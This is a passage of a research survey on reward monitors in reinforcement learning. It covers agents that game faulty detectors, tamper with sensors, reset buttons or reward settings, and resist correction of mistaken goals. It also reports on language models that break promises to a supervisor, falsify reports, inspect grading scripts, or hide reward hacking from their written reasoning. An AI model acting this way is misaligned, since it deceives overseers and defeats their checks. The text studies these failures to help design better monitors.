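|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up worthless ore at a square it rates 60% likely to hold gold, then leaves | digs repeatedly in the same squares | digs in several squares |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen chores | goes in and does them | stays outside | goes in and does them |

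In the traffic task, a car collects a package and drives home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method always concludes that the car has not run a red light.

The true monitor state does record the offence, and the car is penalised when it gets home. In the 2022 version of the task, the car received 1 for getting home, or −1 if it had run a red light. Li and colleagues put the chance of red at 36% for a blind crossing, so one such crossing cut the average reward for getting home from 1 to 0.28. If the penalty had depended on the car's own estimate, the car could have reversed without being penalised and so gamed the monitor.

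In the kitchen task, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of already being done, and the robot can find out only by entering the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step outside as a new one-in-three chance that a given chore is done. After ten steps, the robot's estimate that the chore is done reaches 98%, so it has no reason to enter. The naive method also wrongly assumes something, namely that no chore is done, but this sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing.

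Agents using temporal dependency modelling learned about as quickly as agents with access to the true events, and reached a similar final reward. Agents with memory but no estimate of the monitor state made little progress in any task. For the traffic task, the kitchen task and a third task in robotics, Li and colleagues trained the estimators on 2,000 episodes per task of random behaviour with true labels. In the traffic task, they also used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as an event detector without training it for the task, and it was nearly as useful as a detector trained on the labelled data.

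The agents received true rewards during training but didn't need them afterwards. This suggests a remedy for the delivery robot. During training, people could test its wheels for residue at the kitchen door and base the penalty on the result. Rinsing until the display changed would then earn 8 − 30 = −22, and the robot would learn to wash. The designer could still show it the unreliable monitor state, since a false reading would no longer save it from the penalty. If the robot kept learning after deployment, with penalties based on the faulty record, the incentive to rinse would return.

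Li and colleagues also prove that seeing the true events makes no difference to optimal behaviour if the agent observes and remembers the full world state. The proof requires that the world state and the agent's action determine the events. A detector that misreads rinses at random doesn't meet this condition. A robot could observe everything about the washroom and still not know whether the monitor had recorded a wash, so it could gain from seeing the display.

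### When the reward follows the estimate

True rewards are often unavailable, even in training. The designer may then have to compute rewards from the same fallible detector that supplies the monitor state.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a detector on a fixed set of labelled examples, then deliberately let the agent use it to work out both its monitor state and its reward for any new task. The agent never sees the true labels while it learns. If the detector mistook an orange ball for a red one, an agent told to find something red would receive the full reward at the orange ball and have no reason to look further. Li and colleagues judged the trained agents by the true labels and found that they performed the tasks reliably in a grid world and a robotics simulation, so any errors in those detectors were not serious enough to spoil the results.

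Prob-IRM goes further, because it also has to learn the reward machine. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced the method, and Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, extended it to neural networks and continuous worlds. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and noisy sensors give a probability for each event at each step.
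2. The method draws several possible event sequences from these probabilities.
3. A logic program looks for a small machine that explains most of them, and may leave unlikely sequences unexplained.
4. The agent learns a policy that takes the world state and the estimated machine state as input.
5. If the estimates at the end of runs disagree too much with the true outcomes, the method learns a new machine.

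In the extended version, the agent's reward for each step, apart from shaping, is

(change in the estimated probability of success) − (change in the estimated probability of failure).

An agent can therefore earn reward by raising the estimate. In an example by Parac and colleagues, the agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office on a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Because coffee is rare, a detection is correct only 65% of the time. If the agent stays where it is and the sensor gives the same reading twice more, the estimate rises to 88% and then 96%, although the agent has learned nothing new. If the office sensor were perfect, the reward for then reaching the office would rise from about 0.65 to 0.96.

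This is the same updating error as in the gold-mining task, but here the agent receives a reward for it. Hiding the estimate would make little difference to an agent that remembers the sensor readings, since it could count the repeated readings itself.

Parac and colleagues report that the error had minimal practical effect in their experiments. The method also has a partial safeguard, because it always receives the true outcome of each run. If an agent regularly inflated its estimated chance of success to 50% without finishing the task, the average disagreement in step 5 would be about 0.69, above the 0.6 threshold at which the method searches for a new machine. But this safeguard only replaces the machine and doesn't penalise the agent. If the reported scores use the same estimated rewards, they can't confirm that the effect was minimal, because lingering at the coffee machine would raise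 them too.

### How much noise the method tolerates

The 2024 experiments used three tasks in the office world: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. Parać and colleagues set the chance that a detection was correct at 90%, 80% or 50%. They first added noise only to the sensor for the first required event, or to both the coffee and mail sensors in the coffee-and-mail task. Agents often did as well as agents given a hand-written machine, after a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest version of the coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of the four-place task. When every sensor was noisy in the coffee task, runs at 50% didn't finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical accuracy was about 75%.

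The extended version solved nearly all of its tasks when detections were correct 90% or 80% of the time, including three that required the agent to touch moving balls in a particular order. One difficult set of maps lowered the average on the four-place task at 80%. An older method that treated its sensor readings as correct did well in the office without noise but much worse with it.

Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate. When detections were correct 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, less well on four and badly on five. If each of five detections has an 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time, so the method has few error-free examples to learn from.

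When every sensor in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct hand-written one. The hand-written machine can move straight from the start to success if the sensors report coffee and the office together. False readings made this move seem slightly possible at every step, and over a long run the small probabilities added up until the run ended too early. They added up more slowly in the learned machine. A designer with unreliable sensors therefore can't assume that the most faithful translation of a rule will make the best monitor.

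### Using knowledge of the detector's errors

A monitor can make better use of a faulty detector if it accounts for the detector's error rates. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to detect events in images. It measures how often the model reports each event when the event is present and when it is absent, then weighs each report accordingly. The monitor also includes physical constraints. For example, a robot can't open a locked drawer, so the monitor gives little weight to a report that the drawer is open if the robot hasn't unlocked it. In a grid world, a robotics task and a 3D collection task, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with other rewards based on vision-language models.

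The reward for each step is the change in the monitor's estimate of the total the agent has earned so far. Before discounting and extra shaping rewards, these changes add up to the final estimate, so an agent that gains from a false report loses that gain if later evidence contradicts the report. For the delivery robot, this would help only if the evidence arrived before the end of the run, for instance from a residue sensor just inside the kitchen door.

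Measured error rates may also stop being accurate once the agent adapts to the detector. Suppose a designer observes a robot that runs a full wash in 90% of its cycles and a rinse in the other 10%, with e = 0.5. A recorded wash is real with probability 0.9/0.95, or about 95%. The designer makes the penalty proportional to the remaining 5% chance of contamination, so every entry after a recorded wash carries a penalty of about 1.6. But a robot that washes and a robot that rinses until the display changes leave the same record, so both receive this penalty. The first now earns 4.4 and the second earns 6.4, the same difference of 2 as before.

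Once the robot has learned to rinse every time, none of its recorded washes is real, but the monitor still treats each one as 95% reliable. To notice this, the designer has to measure the error rates again on the trained robot, using a test that doesn't depend on the washroom sensor.

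## Agents that can act on the monitor itself

A robot that rinses until the display changes exploits the washroom sensor's errors without altering the sensor. A more capable robot might cover the sensor, change the monitor's settings or overwrite the recorded state. Whether it has a reason to do so, and whether seeing the monitor state adds to that reason, depends on how the parts of the whole system affect one another.

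### A diagram of the monitor

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to answer such questions in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards and circles represent other relevant variables. A solid arrow means that one variable may affect another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable when it decides.

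For the delivery robot, the main line of solid arrows is

action → world → detected event → monitor state → reward.

The world also affects the reward directly, through the 10 for delivery and the 4 for washing. If the robot is informed, the diagram has an extra dotted arrow from the monitor state to the robot's next action.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal, also known as a control incentive, in two parts. The agent must be able to cause an event, and the event must in turn increase the reward it receives. Two rules let a designer check for such incentives by looking at the arrows:

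- An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of its actions to a reward.
- If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain only by making the variable more informative.

The monitor state lies on a path from action to reward with or without the dotted arrow. Hiding the state therefore prevents the robot from reacting to it but doesn't remove the incentive to influence it.

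If a separate screen only displays the monitor's state and only the robot reads it, the screen, unlike the monitor, can affect the reward only through the robot's own actions. The robot may therefore gain by keeping the screen readable, but not by falsifying it.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. The designer needs to know the rewards to find out how strong the incentive is.

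### What a reset button is worth

Suppose a maintenance button in the corridor always returns the monitor to its clean state. Pressing the button reduces the robot's reward by 1 and doesn't remove the chemicals from its wheels. The robot passes through the store on half of its trips and doesn't remember its route once it is in the corridor.

| Robot | Average reward without the button | Average reward with the button | Gain |
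|---|---|---|---|
| informed | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| uninformed | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The informed robot presses the button only when it is contaminated. The uninformed robot presses it on every trip and gains twice as much from it, because the button also saves it from washing when it is clean. Hiding the state therefore makes the button more attractive for any chance of passing through the store between about 4% and 100%. Both robots carry chemicals into the kitchen on half of their trips with the button and on none without it.

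A robot that remembers its route gains 3 on every contaminated trip, whether or not it sees the monitor's state. Hiding the state discourages interference only when the robot can't be sure its attempt worked, as with the unreliable rinse and the request for a waiver.

The button is one of several ways to reach the reward.

| What the robot changes | Example | Path to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| the world | runs a full wash | action → world → event → monitor state → reward |
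| the detector | covers the sensor in the store | action → detector → event → monitor state → reward |
| the recorded state | presses the reset button | action → monitor state → reward |
| the monitor's table | lowers the penalty from 30 to 0 | action → table → reward |

The designer wants the robot to use the first path. Everitt and colleagues call interference with the detector "RF-input tampering" (RF stands for reward function) and interference with the table "reward function tampering". Interference with the recorded state could count as either, depending on whether the designer regards that state as an input to the reward function or as part of it. A one-second rinse that satisfies a badly worded rule is neither, because it changes the world without interfering with the monitor.

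The ways an agent can reach the monitor aren't always obvious. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score from inside the game.

Moving the reset button out of the robot's reach removes an arrow from the diagram, which removes the robot's incentive to tamper with the button. But Everitt and colleagues don't expect barriers such as isolation and encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

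### Judging plans by the current reward function

A standard agent values each future state by the reward function that will be in force when it gets there. If the agent can change that function, it can make its plan look better by changing it. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code, is to judge the whole plan by the function in force now. At step k, the two kinds of agent maximise

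standard: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over all future steps t

remedy: the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over all future steps t,

where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ stands for the reward function's settings at that step.

Suppose the delivery robot is contaminated and can lower the penalty to 0 through a settings menu, but using the menu reduces its reward by 1. A standard robot expects 10 − 1 = 9 from changing the penalty and going straight in, so it prefers this to washing, which is worth 6. A robot that evaluates the same plan using the current penalty of 30 expects 10 − 1 − 30 = −21, so it washes.

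The remedy has two versions because the agent's later choices will follow whatever reward function it has at the time. In one version the agent takes this into account when it plans, and in the other it plans as though its current reward function will last. Everitt and colleagues compare the two in a small grid world where the designer wants the agent to collect diamonds. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the value of rocks and diamonds itself by stepping on certain tiles.

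| Optimal agent | What happens to the reward function | What the agent collects |
|---|---|---|
| standard | the agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable | both |
| remedy, expects its goals to change | the agent avoids the user and the tiles to preserve the mistake | rocks |
| remedy, plans as though its goals will last | the agent leaves the tiles alone and lets the user correct it | diamonds |

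This matters for monitors because designers find mistakes in them. The delivery robot's monitor penalises only the first breach, so a robot of the second kind that had already broken the rule could have a reason to stop the designer from fixing that mistake. A robot of the third kind would have no such reason, but it also wouldn't protect a correct monitor from accidental changes.

Both versions assume that the reward function's settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If staff unlocked the kitchen whenever the penalty setting read zero, the robot could gain by changing the setting even though it still judged its plans by the current penalty.

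### Why the monitor state remains a target

The remedy protects a monitor's table of transitions and rewards. It can also protect the detector's settings if the detector is a program the robot can run on imagined situations. Suppose the detector registers a wash after 60 seconds of running water, and the robot could lower this threshold to one second. A robot that judged its plan by the current threshold would expect a one-second rinse to leave it contaminated, so it would gain nothing by lowering the threshold.

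Tape over the sensor in the store is harder to deal with. The robot would correctly predict a dark image, and the current program would find no store in it. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that anyone can run a reward function on an arbitrary input, but that it is harder to test the relationship between the world and the input this way.

The remedy can't protect the monitor state by also holding it fixed, because a contaminated robot would then expect the penalty even after a full wash. Washing first would be worth 10 − 4 − 30 = −24 and going straight in −20, so the robot would have no reason to wash. The rule works only if the robot expects its actions to change the monitor state. In the product MDP, the robot can plan to change that state, as it does its location. A robot that holds the table and the detector fixed therefore still values pressing the reset button at 9 and washing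 at 6.

If the robot plans with a model of the world, the designer can narrow this gap by having the planner run its own copy of the automaton on predicted events and ignore any prediction about the recorded state. The button isn't an event in the automaton's table, so pressing it and going in would be worth 10 − 1 − 30 = −21. This fits the framework of Everitt and colleagues, whose remedy can use reward functions that depend on the history.

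But if the copy starts from the recorded state at each new step, a robot that has pressed the button by accident will afterwards plan as though it were clean. The copy also can't help with false events, such as a false wash reading that the robot has learned to trigger. A robot that learns by trial and error from the monitor's actual rewards has no such copy, so it receives 9 when it presses the button and learns to press it again.

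### When the agent needs the monitor to be accurate

An agent has less reason to corrupt the reward function's observations if it relies on the same observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. A restraining bolt has its own sensors, so an agent can cover them without blocking its own observations.

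Showing the agent the monitor's state could restore some of the restraint, because an agent that spoils the monitor's record also spoils its own information. This doesn't work if the robot uses the state only to avoid penalties. Once it has covered the sensor in the store, the monitor records no violations on any trip, so the robot has no penalties left to avoid.

The robot will therefore leave the sensor alone only if it needs the state for something else. Suppose chemical residue makes its wheels slip, so it has to drive slowly along the corridor when contaminated, and driving slowly reduces its reward by c. A robot with no record of its route and no reliable display has to drive slowly on every trip. If half of its trips pass through the store, an honest informed robot earns 8 − c/2 on average, and one that has covered the sensor earns 10 − c. Leaving the sensor alone therefore earns more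 only if c is above 4, the amount of reward the robot loses by washing.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Hibbard to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. A robot that remembers crossing the store would still believe it was contaminated after covering the sensor or pressing the button, so it would still be penalized. This works only if the designer can interpret the robot's beliefs correctly and the robot has the relevant information. The party robot can't perceive a guest's age, so a reward based on its beliefs couldn't replace the bolt's sensors.

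### Rewards that count even when nobody reports them

A designer can also make the reward independent of the monitor and use the monitor only to report that reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalises this arrangement. Its monitor determines whether the agent observes the reward, whereas the monitors described so far track a rule. The paper's example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody is there to object, but the spill is just as undesirable. The robot should not conclude that spilling is harmless, or that damaging the sensors is a good way to avoid criticism.

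At each step, the agent observes both the environment's state sᵉ and the monitor's state sᵐ, and chooses an action for each, aᵉ and aᵐ. The environment generates a reward rᵉ, which the agent doesn't observe directly. It receives a substitute r̂ᵉ, which the monitor function M produces from rᵉ, sᵐ and aᵐ. The substitute can also be ⊥, which means that the agent observes no reward at that step. The monitor may add a visible reward rᵐ of its own, such as a charge for using it. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

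the sum of γᵗ⁻¹ × (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ) over all steps t,

which contains the true reward rᵉ and not the substitute.

In the corresponding diagram, the monitor state affects what the agent observes, but it affects rᵉ only through the agent's later actions. The agent can therefore increase rᵉ by acting on the monitor only if doing so makes its observations more informative. However, if the monitor's own reward includes a penalty for monitoring, the agent also has a reason to switch monitoring off.

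The choice of objective also determines whether seeing the monitor is risky. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty depends on a residue test at the kitchen door, and the test runs on a share u of its trips. The robot knows it has come through the store.

| Value the robot puts on an untested entry | It can't see whether the test is running | It can see whether the test is running |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | washes every time if u is above 2/15, otherwise never | washes only when the test is running |
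| the penalty it learned from tested entries | washes every time | washes every time |

A robot that treats a missing penalty as no penalty will comply fully if the designer hides the test's status and runs the test on more than about 13% of trips. If the robot can see the status, it breaks the rule on every untested trip, however few there are. A robot with the objective of Parisi and colleagues washes whether or not it can see the status, once it has learned the value of contaminated entries.

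### Learning a reward from partial observations

An agent can pursue a reward it doesn't see only if it can infer that reward from others it does see. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent can't tell apart from the true one. Their method keeps a table of estimated rewards, updates it whenever the agent observes a reward, and trains the agent on the estimates. They prove that this method finds an optimal policy for solvable problems with countably many states and actions. The proof assumes that the agent can keep visiting every combination of environment and monitor state, that it has some chance of observing the reward for every action in every environment state, and that every reward it observes is true.

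In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replace the table with a neural network, called a reward model, that can estimate rewards in situations it wasn't trained on. They test it on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a ten-by-ten grid room. The robot's reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for a wet one and -0.2 for the floor.

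In the first experiment, the robot saw its reward only if it asked for monitoring, and each request reduced its reward by 0.2. With the reward model, it learned to water the plants almost optimally and soon stopped asking. A robot that counted missing rewards as zero kept asking all the time. A third robot, which learned only from steps with visible rewards, kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

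In the second experiment, monitoring was always on in the left half of the room and always off in the right half. By the definition above, this problem is unsolvable, because no observation can show the robot that plants on the right need water too. The robot with the reward model still watered the plants properly in both halves. It could see whether monitoring was on, but the reward model received only the environment's state and the robot's action, so the estimated reward for watering a plant couldn't drop just because monitoring was off.

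This kind of inference fails when the unmonitored area contains something new. Mohammedalamen and Bowling placed cacti in the right half, where watering one reduced the reward by 1 but the robot never saw the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants. They then trained 500 reward models on the same monitored experience. To make the agent cautious, they drew ten models for each update and used only the one that gave the agent the lowest value. In a further experiment with unfamiliar plants, the ordinary agent watered one type about four times per episode, though this varied a lot between runs. The cautious agent watered that type about a fifth as often, but it still watered familiar plants slightly more often than the ordinary agent did.

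None of these worlds gave the robot a way to damage the monitor or to produce false rewards. The assumption that observed rewards are true also rules out a delivery robot that tricks the washroom sensor. A reward model trained on the false readings would assign a false wash the same reward as a real one, and the robot would act on that estimate whether or not it was being monitored. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave untruthful rewards to future work. All their agents received the monitor state, so the experiments don't show how an agent without it would have behaved.

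### Language models and their graders

Developers often train language models with a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's outputs, for example by running tests on its code. The grader supplies the reward, as the monitor does for the delivery robot. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

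Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish seeking reward from following the wishes of a company's leaders by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one behaviour and company leaders who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. If the model cares only about the leaders' wishes, each copy should follow the leaders. The more the copies follow the grader instead, the more the model seeks reward.

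Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
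|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and it also grew in a second honesty test, where the model could falsify a report. The researchers also measured harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 programming tests. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more strongly, while their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests also responded more strongly to beliefs about the grader than the original models did.

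These results come from one training run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

The experiments are more relevant to a monitor's reward table than to its state, because the documents changed what the models believed the grader rewards in general, and no model saw a live display of its current standing. The results still suggest that a model with a strong tendency to seek reward would use such a display to decide when to comply. A designer could test this by running the same model with and without the display, but the result might be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and followed the user's preference.

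A model may still learn about a grader that is hidden from it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions opened the grading script or searched for information about the grader in up to a third of runs.

A monitor can also affect what people can read about an agent's behavior. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model came to mention reward hacking less often, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became more common. This is relevant to designers who let an agent write its own account of the monitor's state, because a penalty on that account gives the agent a reason to change what it writes, even if it keeps breaking the rule. The run didn't test whether a model should see a monitor's state.
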